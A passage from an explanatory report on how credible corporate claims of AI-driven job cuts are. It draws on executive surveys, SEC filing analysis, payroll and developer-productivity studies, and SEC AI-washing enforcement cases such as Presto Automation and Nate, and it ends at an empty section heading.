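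Surveys with different wording produce much lower figures. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that 9% of chief executives of large US companies told the consultancy KPMG they planned to cut their workforce in 2026 because of AI investments, while 55% expected AI to increase their hiring. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* found that 14% of respondents in 2026 said AI had reduced headcount at their organisation over the past year. The samples differ, but the word "anticipation" probably explains much of the gap. An executive who made an ordinary cut while hoping AI would help the remaining staff could say the cut was in anticipation of AI, but might not say AI had caused it.

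In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount within a year, more than twice the 14% who reported a reduction in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 39% expected a reduction over the following year. If respondents overestimate by the same factor again, about 17% will report one in 2027. This is a rough estimate, and it could well be too low because AI has improved quickly.

Companies can reverse a hiring freeze more easily than a layoff. According to CFO Brew, Gartner analyst Nate Suda described companies that budget for a post but leave it empty, checking every month whether they can manage without it. He called this a "live experiment". It is a better test of AI than layoffs, because the company can fill the post as soon as the work starts to suffer.

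### What a company loses by crediting AI

By August 2026 more executives were denying that AI had replaced anyone. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) reviewed several recent cases:

- Kruti Patel Goyal, chief executive of the online marketplace Etsy, said its 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI".
- Jack Conte of Patreon, where fans pay creators, said its 20% reduction was not based on a belief that AI could replace people.
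- Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, said 4,800 eliminated roles were "not being replaced by AI".

All three also said that AI was changing how their companies worked or the skills they needed. An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company had looked for wording that covered both points. Such denials therefore deserve as much caution as boasts about AI. A company that dismisses people because it now needs different skills may be telling the truth when it says that AI didn't replace them, even if it would have kept them without AI.

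Public anger helps explain the change. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,287 US adults that August, 61% thought AI would leave most people with fewer economic opportunities, while 21% thought it would leave them with more. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts the layoffs, told Axios that a reputation for trying hard to replace employees with software can "taint a company". It may put off potential recruits, as well as customers who want to speak to a person. Union pressure and new laws on reporting AI layoffs also give companies reasons to avoid the subject.

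Attributing layoffs to AI can also make the remaining staff less willing to use it. Ma's team found that employees' reviews of their companies became much more negative about AI after such layoffs. Reviews were already becoming more negative about AI. According to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*, the review site Glassdoor found that 81% of AI-related reviews were positive in 2019 and 43% in 2026. Ma also found that companies whose employees were more positive about AI tended to be more productive, and argues that fear of losing jobs cancels out some of AI's benefits. That may be right, but people at struggling companies are also more likely to complain about everything, including AI.

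Employers who keep quiet for these reasons would make AI's effect look smaller than it is. Resume Genius, another résumé site, surveyed 1,000 US workers laid off within the past two years. CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026) reports that 22% said their employer had confirmed that AI or automation contributed, and another 31% suspected it. The suspicions are weak evidence, since laid-off workers rarely see the reasons for the decision. Even the 22% is hard to reconcile with Challenger's count of AI cuts. If it held for all US layoffs in the first eleven months of 2026, employers would have told about 4 million people that AI or automation played a part, almost 30 times Challenger's count. Employers may tell staff things they don't announce, but the survey's respondents were probably also unusual.

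By Spence's argument, a company that credits AI for job cuts when doing so angers its staff and customers is somewhat more believable than one that did so in early 2026, when the claim caused less anger.

### How companies write about AI in their filings

Companies have less freedom in SEC filings than in interviews, so filings are a useful check on how much of their AI talk describes systems they actually use. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) examined 33,064 annual, quarterly and current reports from companies that had belonged to the S&P 500 at some point from 2017 to 2025, and analyzed 26,279 passages about AI found by keyword search.

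Karasan classed a passage as operational if it named the company or one of its units, an AI technology and an application, and said the technology was in use or the company had finished introducing it. A statement that a company uses machine learning to route customer requests would qualify, but a plan to build such a system would not. A small language model first sorted the passages and missed almost half of the operational ones. Karasan then corrected the totals using 1,000 passages that a person had labelled with some help from AI. This raised the operational share for the whole period from 11.6% to 16.5% (95% confidence interval 14.0% to 19.0%).

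| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.3 | 185.4 |
| Operational passages per 100 filings | 7.6 | 24.9 |
| Share describing operational use | 25.8% | 13.5% |
| Share describing plans | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Share describing pilots | 0.8% | 0% |
| Share that is general or uncertain | 66.4% | 80.6% |

AI passages became 6.3 times as common, while operational passages, which describe AI in use, became 3.3 times as common. About 89% of the increase in AI passages came from those that did not describe AI in use. Karasan calls this dilution, because reports of use increased but other discussion of AI increased faster. Karasan distinguishes it from displacement, in which general discussion replaces reports of use and the number of operational passages falls.

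Many of the non-operational passages may be warnings about the risks of AI, which companies are unlikely to write to impress investors. The halving of the operational share therefore does not show that companies have become less honest. Only about 6% of recent AI passages describe plans. Executives who tell a survey that they cut jobs in anticipation of AI apparently write much less about such expectations in filings, which investors could use in court.

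Reports of AI use also grew later than general talk about it. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, AI passages rose 61% while operational passages stayed at about nine per 100 filings, so most of the new talk that year was not about operational use. Operational passages then rose to 25 per 100 filings in 2024 and 39 in 2025, more than four times the 2023 level.

Karasan measures what companies wrote, not whether it was true. A false claim that a system is in use counts the same as a true one, and three passages about the same chatbot count as three. The study therefore can't show how many companies use AI or how many jobs it affects. Ma's team studied about 10,000 transcripts of earnings calls. Managers were consistently optimistic about AI, but their optimism had no significant relationship with their companies' productivity.

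Yu and Li (2026), in *From Clerks to Agentic AI*, compared AI wording in the filings of five large US financial companies with the companies' labour cost per employee. They found no clear relationship (coefficient 0.011, standard error 0.022). Five companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and labour cost per employee is a poor measure of job cuts. A bank that dismissed half its staff at every pay level would halve its wage bill without changing its labour cost per employee.

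### How researchers label a company as AI washing

Some researchers try to identify companies that overstate what their AI does by comparing what they say about AI with what they invest in it. Wen and Guo describe how Boyuan Li measured the gap between US companies' AI talk and their research spending and AI patents. The gap exceeded Li's thresholds in about 10.8% of company-quarters (one company in one quarter), a share that depends on where Li set them. The method doesn't check whether any particular statement is false, and it can mislabel honest companies. For example, a retailer that rents an excellent AI system from a supplier may have no AI patents and little research spending. Patents also don't show that a company has put its inventions to use.

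Wen and Guo built a larger dataset of 88,412 company-quarters from 4,892 companies listed in mainland China. They first flagged a company as a possible AI washer if it ranked in the top quarter of its industry for AI talk and the bottom quarter for AI investment. Every industry has a top and a bottom quarter, so this rule could flag some companies even if all of them were honest.

Wen and Guo's count of 21,847 flagged company-quarters is also hard to believe. The rule could flag at most about 22,100, a quarter of the total, and only if all the heaviest talkers were also among the lowest investors. Their count would mean that nearly 99% of them were. If talk and investment were unrelated, the rule would flag about 5,500. Either the count or the description of the rule is probably wrong.

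Six experts then reviewed 6,000 of the flagged cases and 2,000 others. They agreed well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Because experts who rely on the same incomplete evidence can agree and still be wrong, Wen and Guo also compared the labels with 1,247 company-quarters in which China's securities regulator had confirmed violations involving AI claims. The labels identified 91.3% of them. This is the best evidence that the labels are at least somewhat accurate, although two of the experts were former enforcement officers at the regulator and may have recognised some cases. The regulator's records are less useful for finding honest companies that the experts wrongly labelled, because a company the regulator hasn't punished may simply have escaped investigation.

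Wen and Guo also trained an AI system to detect AI washing from companies' reports, images and earnings-call videos. It scored 0.882 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The score mostly reflects agreement with the labels, not with proven facts. Some of the system's success also comes from overlap between its evidence and the way cases were selected: it uses patents, hiring and research spending as evidence, and low AI investment had helped to select the cases.

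Neither method can show whether a company falsely blamed AI for job cuts. For claims about capability, the labels are more useful for choosing which companies to inspect than for judging them. In a trial with 14 regulatory analysts, the system's reports cut case review time by 43%, and the analysts could then examine the evidence themselves.

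## What surveys, payroll data and experiments show across firms

Companies that announce AI job cuts are a small and unusual group. Economists have studied AI's effects at other companies by surveying executives confidentially, comparing payroll records and measuring software developers' output.

### What executives tell central banks

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026 and used business panels run by three central banks and an Australian university. Executives reported how AI had affected their number of employees and sales per employee over the past three years, and how they expected it to affect both over the next three. For each question, they chose from five answers,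 ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. To calculate averages, the researchers counted changes of more than 5% as 7.5% and smaller changes as 2.5%.

| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms reporting no effect on jobs so far | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | Over 90% |
| Average effect on jobs, past three years | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% | About 0 |
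| Expected effect on jobs, next three years | −1.2% | −1.4% | Smaller | Smaller | −0.7% |
| Expected effect on sales per employee, next three years | +2.3% | +1.9% | +0.9% | +0.9% | +1.4% |

The US fall of 0.09% amounts to about 120,000 of the country's roughly 135 million private-sector jobs. Challenger counted about 72,000 job cuts attributed to AI from 2023 to 2025. The two figures measure different things, because the survey subtracts any hiring that AI led to and includes posts that firms left empty. An average this small is also uncertain. Still, the executives' private answers give no reason to think the public total was wildly exaggerated.

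The averages could miss very deep cuts because any reduction of more than 5% is counted as 7.5%. A company that cut 40% of its staff because of AI, as Block says it did, would count as a 7.5% fall. About 8% of firms expected AI to reduce their workforce by more than 5% over the next three years. If the reductions at those firms averaged 15%, the expected fall across all firms would be about 1.3% instead of 0.7%.

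On the other hand, executives may expect too much change. Yotzov and colleagues compared executives' past employment forecasts with what happened at their firms. Firms that forecast 10 percentage points more employment growth than others grew only about 4.7 points more. UK executives have also revised their forecasts quickly. In early 2025 they expected AI to cut jobs by 0.8% over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.4%. Yotzov and colleagues planned a second wave of the survey for May to July 2026, adding Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea.

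Finance chiefs gave similar answers. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 financial executives for Duke University and the Federal Reserve banks of Richmond and Atlanta (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, 2026). The main survey ran from 11 November to 16 December 2025, according to the Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026). The researchers asked executives to estimate the percentage change that AI had caused in revenue, employment and other results in 2025 and would cause in 2026. Half of the executives said AI would replace no roles at their company, 44% said it would replace at least some, and the rest were unsure.

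Scaled up to the whole economy, their answers implied that AI would reduce US employment by about 502,000 in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 262,000 to 741,000. That is less than 0.4% of the workforce, but 3.5 times the number of cuts that employers had publicly attributed to AI by the end of November. Large firms expected a fall of 0.7%, while small firms expected a slight rise. Some of the 502,000 will be jobs that companies never fill, and some of the expected losses may not happen. But the comparison suggests that announcements as a whole miss much of AI's effect on employment, even though individual ones can exaggerate it.

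*Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, gives more recent figures for the bank's region. In August 2026, 61% of service firms there were using AI, up from 40% a year earlier. Of those using it, 4% had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, up from 1% in 2025. About 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, 13% had hired more, and just over a third had retrained staff. No manufacturers reported AI layoffs in either year.

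Firms in the New York Fed's region have overestimated their AI layoffs before. In 2025 a handful expected to lay off workers because of AI soon, but the New York Fed warned that about the same share had expected to do so the year before, "when in fact very few did", according to HR Dive.

The effect may now be growing. The Federal Reserve's October field report found AI starting to reduce employment in five of the bank's 12 districts, according to *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026). Field reports collect accounts from local businesses, so they can show a change before official statistics do, but they don't measure its size.

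### Why private answers differ from public claims

Executives have little reason to slant their answers to a central bank's survey. The answers aren't published under the company's name, so they can't lift its share price, impress its customers or anger a union. The US and UK panels don't pay their members, and staff recruit them by telephone to confirm who they are.

The survey also measures something different from what a press release reports. Suppose a company with 20,000 employees cuts 1,000 jobs, 200 of them because AI now does the work. It could truthfully announce that it is cutting 1,000 jobs as it adopts AI. In the survey, which covers only AI's effect, it would correctly report a fall in employment of less than 5%, and the researchers would count that as 2.5%, or 500 jobs rather than the actual 200.

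Confidential answers can still be wrong. The executives in the four-country survey used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so many probably relied on what colleagues told them. Some may also have chosen "no impact" when the effect was too small to notice. A firm with 300 employees that doesn't replace one departing clerk has lost 0.3% of its jobs. If every US firm that reported no effect had lost 0.3%, the average US decline would be about 0.36%, four times the published figure.

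Executives also seem to overestimate productivity gains, or at least to report them early. Baslandze and colleagues calculated the gain implied by each executive's other answers by subtracting the change in employment that AI had caused from the change in revenue. The implied gain for 2025 averaged 0.6%. When asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker, the same executives gave answers about three times as high. The researchers suggest that better products and faster work take time to bring in revenue. That is plausible, since the directly reported gains for 2025 were close to the 1.8% implied for 2026. But the 2026 figure is a forecast, and the executives may have been too optimistic about both years.

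The gains in revenue per worker were mostly at firms that invested in AI to improve their products or reach more customers. Firms that invested in it to reduce labour costs did not report reliably larger gains. A company's claim that AI has made it more productive can therefore be true even if AI has replaced none of its workers.

### Young workers in payroll data

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses them to compare jobs more and less exposed to AI. According to Yotzov and colleagues' summary, AI had reduced the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the most exposed occupations. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall.

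The method compares jobs that are more and less exposed to AI within the same firm. If an insurer has a bad year and hires fewer people of every kind, the comparison removes that shared decline and leaves any extra decline among, say, young programmers compared with young sales staff. The 16% is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that 16% of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the more exposed jobs fell 6% while employment in the others grew 12%, the relative fall would be about 16% (0.94 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 0.84).

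Comparing jobs within firms can't rule out every other cause. If many companies had hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic, or had begun sending junior programming work to India, US payrolls would show the same difference between younger and older workers. Both happened at some of the companies that announced AI cuts. The difference fits AI taking over simple tasks, but it also fits offshoring, because companies tend to send simpler work abroad first.

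The Yale Budget Lab used a national household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole labour market had changed since ChatGPT's release, and compared this with the early years of computers and the internet. Its newer analysis, with data to March 2026, found no statistically significant fall in employment in the sectors most exposed to AI, according to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*.

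The ADP and Yale results could both be right. If workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations make up 2% of all employment, a 16% fall among them is about 0.3% of the total. That would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in a household survey, especially if some of them moved to other occupations. The results would conflict only if the ADP result implied mass unemployment or the Yale result proved that AI had affected nobody.

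Other studies have looked in different places:

- Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found near-zero effects of chatbots on earnings and employment in Denmark up to 2024. That was before companies had coding agents that could work for hours alone.
- A study of US job advertisements on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, found that hiring had slowed since late 2022 but saw little sign of a separate fall in demand for AI-exposed occupations. This is some evidence against the ADP result, although advertisements don't always show the age or experience of the person an employer ends up hiring.
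- Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT cut demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine-learning programming rose 24%. Clients can stop using a freelancer in a week, so AI's effects may appear in freelance markets long before they reach company payrolls.

The forecasting firm Oxford Economics used a more indirect test. It argued in January 2026 that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth should be speeding up, and that in general it was not. That argument is now weaker for the US, where the economist Jason Furman puts growth in output per hour at about 2.8% a year since 2023, faster than before, according to Particle.news. The rise doesn't prove that AI is replacing workers, because heavy investment or a shift towards more productive industries could also cause it. The test is also not very sensitive. If AI did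 the work of 0.1% of employees and total output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by only about 0.1%.

### A company that doubled its code changes

Researchers can measure AI's effect more precisely inside a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by counting pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to check. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

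The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

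To estimate how much of the rise was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools. They then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same over those months. This removes anything that affected everyone at once, such as pressure to hit the target. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. On a logarithmic scale, this is about half of the full increase:

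ln(1.46) ÷ ln(2.09) = 0.38 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 0.51

The true effect could be larger, because the method also removes gains from better AI models that reached everyone in the same month. It could also be smaller, since two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18% from starting to use AI, and the 18% was not statistically significant. The developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so no method can fully separate AI's effect from the enthusiasm of the people who used it most.

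The gain also depended on the age of the project. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A bank with decades-old systems should therefore not expect the same results, particularly as this company did not limit what its developers could spend on AI. He et al. regard the effects as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

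Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality held up in the short term. But the researchers did not measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

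### From more code to more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks output from lines of code to finished software for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less common. They measured how output changed as developers adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

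| Output per developer | Multiple after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose 180% but releases only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks, since people still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for users. Their estimates imply that AI's output is a poor substitute for this human effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows what this means. If C is the amount of code and H the amount of human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1, then

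output = ((C⁻³ + H⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)

If C rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises 24%. Even if C rises without limit, output rises only 26%. Improving the code-writing tools further would therefore barely raise output until AI could also do more of the human work at the next stage or the company hired more people to do it.

Releases are an imperfect measure too, because each one could contain more improvements than before. A 30% rise in their number may understate the gain, so the researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen at any of the four. Most of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found the good ones yet. The study also doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, such as a tool for 20 accountants,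 which can be valuable without reaching a marketplace.

These results show how a true claim about a task can become a false claim about a company. Suppose a company's developers make 2.8 times as many commits as before, and its chief executive announces that AI has made them 2.8 times as productive. The company could then apparently produce the same software with 64% fewer developers (1 − 1 ÷ 2.8). If releases are the better measure, it could do without at most 23% of them (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3). If developers are a tenth of its staff, that is 2.3% of the workforce. Even this could be too many, because the company would lose people who review code, and review is already a bottleneck.

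### Felt speed and measured speed

Programmers in METR's early-2025 trial took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers had to do in open-source projects they knew well. Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%.

Such a gap could arise because waiting for an AI tool or reading its code feels easier than writing code, which makes the time seem to pass faster. Programmers may also have a clearer memory of a bug that AI fixed in a minute than of the half-hour they spent correcting its mistakes. In everyday work they don't do the same task both with and without AI, so these errors can persist for months.

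The 19% figure is now out of date and is not a good reason to reject a claim made in late 2026. It comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools on code they already knew very well. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR also struggled to measure how long a task took when a developer was running several agents at once.

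The refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose 40 of 100 developers get 50% more done with AI and the other 60 get 10% more. If the first 40 refuse to take part, the study will find a gain of 10%, although the average for all 100 is 26%. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that judgement again relied partly on developers' own impressions. The best estimates for recent tools are therefore those that count finished work.

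### Whether weak national effects disprove company claims

National statistics can be evidence against a claim that AI is replacing workers across the economy, but not against a claim about one company, because even a very large layoff is tiny on a national scale. This limits a common argument from critics of AI layoff announcements, that national statistics would show it if AI were really replacing workers. Salesforce, Amazon and Block cut about 38,000 jobs between them in the cases described earlier. Even if AI had replaced all of those workers, and all had worked in the US, the loss would be about 0.03% of private-sector jobs, which is too small for any survey of households or employers to detect.

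Companies that announce AI cuts also differ from the average. The four-country survey found that larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI. In the New York Fed's region, only about 5% of service firms called AI a major strategic investment, and at the median AI-using service firm just 17% of workers used it. An average across all these firms is weak evidence of what happened at a technology company that spent two years rebuilding its work around AI. Early adopters can also be unusually likely to hire. US small businesses that use AI are more likely than others to expect to add staff, Liberty Street Economics reports, perhaps because growing businesses are quicker to try new tools.

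Another reason for caution is that gains from AI can take months to appear. The software company that He and colleagues studied gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and still needed ten months to double its pull requests. A firm that began in the summer of 2026 might not see much of a gain until well into 2027, and would then have to decide whether to use that gain to cut staff or produce more. Most of the studies above end before the summer of 2026, so they can't rule out a larger effect since then.

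Finally, layoff figures leave out the jobs that companies don't refill, which may account for most of AI's effect. In the four-country survey, UK firms that expected AI to lower their employment predicted that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Many of the people who would otherwise have been hired are young, which could explain how AI might reduce early-career employment while layoffs remain low.

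National and regional data are much better for testing predictions about companies in general. Dorsey predicted in February 2026 that most companies would make cuts like Block's within a year. Six months later, only 4% of AI-using service firms in the New York area had recently laid off anyone because of AI. Unless that share rises dramatically by February 2027, his prediction will be wrong, even if everything he said about Block was true.

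## Enforcement by the SEC and private lawsuits over AI claims

To check whether a company told the truth, investigators with legal powers can demand its internal messages and system logs, which provide evidence that national statistics can't. Since 2024 the SEC has brought several cases against companies that overstated what their AI could do. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in its memo *The First Real Test*, and the consultancy StoneTurn both surveyed SEC cases, and none of those cases concerns a company that falsely blamed layoffs on AI.

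### What a fraud case has to prove

Under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, the SEC must prove that a company made a false or misleading statement, that the statement was material, and that whoever made it knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Lawyers call this state of mind scienter.

A true statement can be misleading if it leaves out a fact that investors need to understand it. Silence alone is usually not fraud under this rule, so a company is unlikely to be liable for giving no reason for a layoff.

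A statement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. StoneTurn writes that the SEC considers AI claims material because they bear on a company's competitive position, efficiency and revenue. For uncertain events, courts weigh how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. A 10% chance that AI will save $50 million is worth $5 million on average. That is a quarter of annual profit for a company that earns $20 million a year, but 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion.

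The SEC doesn't always have to prove scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness). Under Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, negligence is enough if a company obtains money through a misleading statement while offering or selling securities. Private investors have a harder task under Rule 10b-5. They must set out facts that make fraud at least as likely as any innocent explanation, usually before they can demand internal documents, and must also show that the false statement caused their losses. *2nd Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Securities Fraud Suit For Lack Of Scienter* (Mealey's Emerging Securities Litigation, 2026) describes how a suit over a virtual health-care company's statements after an $18.5 billion merger failed for lack of scienter. That case was not about AI, but according to *Defending AI-washing claims in the new enforcement era* (Ram, 2026), courts are applying the same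 defences to AI claims.

### Vague praise and forecasts

Courts treat vague praise as "puffery", which they assume a reasonable investor ignores. Amazon's Galetti called AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the internet", which nobody can disprove. But if a company says its system completes 95% of orders without a person, an investigator can check that figure against the logs.

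Forecasts are hard to punish because an honest forecast can turn out wrong. In private lawsuits, a 1995 law also protects a listed company's forward-looking statement if it carries meaningful warnings or if the speaker did not actually know it was false. This safe harbour doesn't cover statements about the present or statements made in an initial public offering, and it doesn't bind the SEC. StoneTurn notes that a standard paragraph about the risks of AI will not protect a company that knows of a specific problem and doesn't disclose it.

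These rules make it riskier for a company to claim that AI has already replaced workers than to predict that it will. HP's statement that AI will lead to job cuts by 2028 is a forecast, while Benioff's statement that he had already cut Salesforce's support staff because he needed fewer people is about the past and present. A company can therefore lower its legal risk by saying that AI "will" do the work rather than that it "does".

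### Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto

The SEC's first AI-washing cases, in March 2024, were against investment advisers. PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations* reports that Delphia, a Toronto firm, said from 2019 to 2023 that it used AI and machine learning in its investment recommendations. It had collected data for this use but never applied AI to it. SEC examiners raised the problem in 2021, but Delphia did not adequately correct its statements until 2023. It paid $225,000.

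Global Predictions, which had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser, paid $175,000. Some of its violations had nothing to do with AI, such as claiming to have beaten International Monetary Fund forecasts by 34% without identifying the forecast. The SEC charged both firms under the Investment Advisers Act, and it can enforce parts of that act without proving intent. In another 2024 settlement over AI claims, a chief executive agreed to pay more than $460,000, which is more than either firm paid, and to accept a five-year ban from the industry, according to Seward & Kissel (2024).

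Presto Automation, the first listed company in the series, sold Presto Voice, which took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes the original version of Presto's own system. For every order, software turned the customer's speech into text, a person abroad read the text and entered the order, and the system read a confirmation back to the customer. These workers were mostly in the Philippines and India. Yet in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that the product eliminated human order taking.

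Presto also told investors that more than 95% of orders needed no "intervention". It was counting only interventions by restaurant staff, and not the work of its own agents abroad. The rate for the same product depends almost entirely on whose work counts:

| Measure for Presto Voice | Orders |
|---|---|
| Without restaurant staff, as Presto told investors in January 2023 | Over 95% |
| Without restaurant staff, average for Presto's own technology, disclosed in December 2023 | 85% |
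| Without any person, newer version on trial from June 2023 | About 30% |
| Without any person, original version | 0% |

A restaurant that used Presto Voice might truthfully have said that it needed fewer people to take orders, even though much of the work had moved abroad. Uri Gal suspects the same will happen at Qantas. A company that says its AI system resolves a given share of cases "without human involvement" may not have counted its contractors.

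The SEC also found that before September 2022 Presto described the technology as its own, although every unit in commercial use ran on another company's AI. To show that the human help was material, the SEC cited an analyst who covered Presto's shares. The analyst did not know that people took most of the orders and would have considered this when rating the shares. In January 2023 a Presto executive objected internally that the company was promoting its accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its filings only after it learned of the SEC's investigation.

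Even with that message, the SEC charged Presto under the section that requires only negligence. Presto had received about $59 million from two private sales of securities during the period, but the SEC imposed no civil penalty. It had considered the company's finances, and Nasdaq had already suspended trading in the shares. The small sanction is therefore weak evidence of how serious the SEC thought the false statements were.

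### Nate and Albert Saniger

Nate was a start-up whose shopping app was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on other companies' websites. In April 2025 the SEC charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with misleading investors who had put in more than $42 million (SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025)). The SEC (2025) alleges that Saniger told one investor that the app automated more than 90% of orders, when contractors entered virtually all of them by hand.

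The government also alleges that Saniger hid the manual work. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the SEC says he told engineers to stand by during demonstrations to complete the test purchases. Quinn Emanuel adds that he allegedly restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and prioritized investors' orders so the app would seem to work smoothly. Proof of this would be strong evidence of his state of mind, because someone who believes his app works has no reason to hide its results.

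Saniger has pleaded not guilty to one count each of securities fraud and wire fraud, and is free on a $250,000 bond. Both cases were still at an early stage in mid-2026. In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September and the court had set a status conference for 5 November. The SEC's civil case had moved more slowly because the agency had to serve Saniger in Spain.

Quinn Emanuel calls this the first case over AI disclosures to head towards trial. The earlier companies settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court had ruled on how far the law reaches. A jury has since decided a similar case, though it concerned automated trading rather than AI specifically. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that Japheth Dillman had told investors the company's trading platform was already running. His co-founder testified against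 him under a plea agreement, and prosecutors won't always have such a witness.

### GenesisAI and other cases of 2026

Cases against AI companies can concern matters other than their AI. GenesisAI ran an online marketplace for AI models. In August 2026, the company and its founder, Archil Cheishvili, settled SEC charges concerning revenue, valuation and customer demand. The marketplace had about 35 models when it opened fully in May 2022, and the SEC doesn't allege that it was fake.

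The SEC (2026) alleges in its complaint that GenesisAI forecast in 2019 that its 2024 revenue would be up to $250 million, but took in only about $40,000 that year, mostly from an email tool. Cheishvili chose the company's valuations himself, raising them from $7.5 million to $204 million in three years while the company had almost no revenue. GenesisAI also advertised more than 25 "partnerships" that were only non-binding memoranda.

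The forecast carried a note that it was "not guaranteed". The SEC argued that the note did not help, because GenesisAI had no customer commitments and so no reasonable basis for expecting the revenue. The same reasoning could apply to an employer that forecasts large savings from an AI system it has never tested. But the SEC would have to show that the employer had no basis for the forecast, not just that it missed the target.

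GenesisAI had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors, or roughly $1,300 each. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), Cheishvili agreed to pay about $109,000 in total, about 2% of the money raised. He did not admit the allegations, and the SEC accused him only of negligence. He must give up $50,000 of profits, before interest, which is close to the roughly $51,000 he made by selling some of his own shares.

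The SEC brought or finished several related cases earlier in the year:

- In April it settled with RYVYL, a payments company that claimed to have its own blockchain technology but resold other companies' services. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for April 2026* (2026) reports that the two founders agreed to civil penalties of $230,464 and five-year bans from running public companies. The facts closely resemble Presto's, with blockchain in place of AI.
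- Also in April, a court entered judgment against a purported investment adviser over false statements in a form it had filed with the SEC. The judgment was by default (SEC's *AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd* (2026)), so it did not test the SEC's evidence.
- In May the SEC (2026) charged Nathan Fuller, who had allegedly raised $12.3 million partly by promising to trade crypto assets with his own AI bots. The SEC says he spent at least $6.2 million on himself.

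### What the SEC now prioritises

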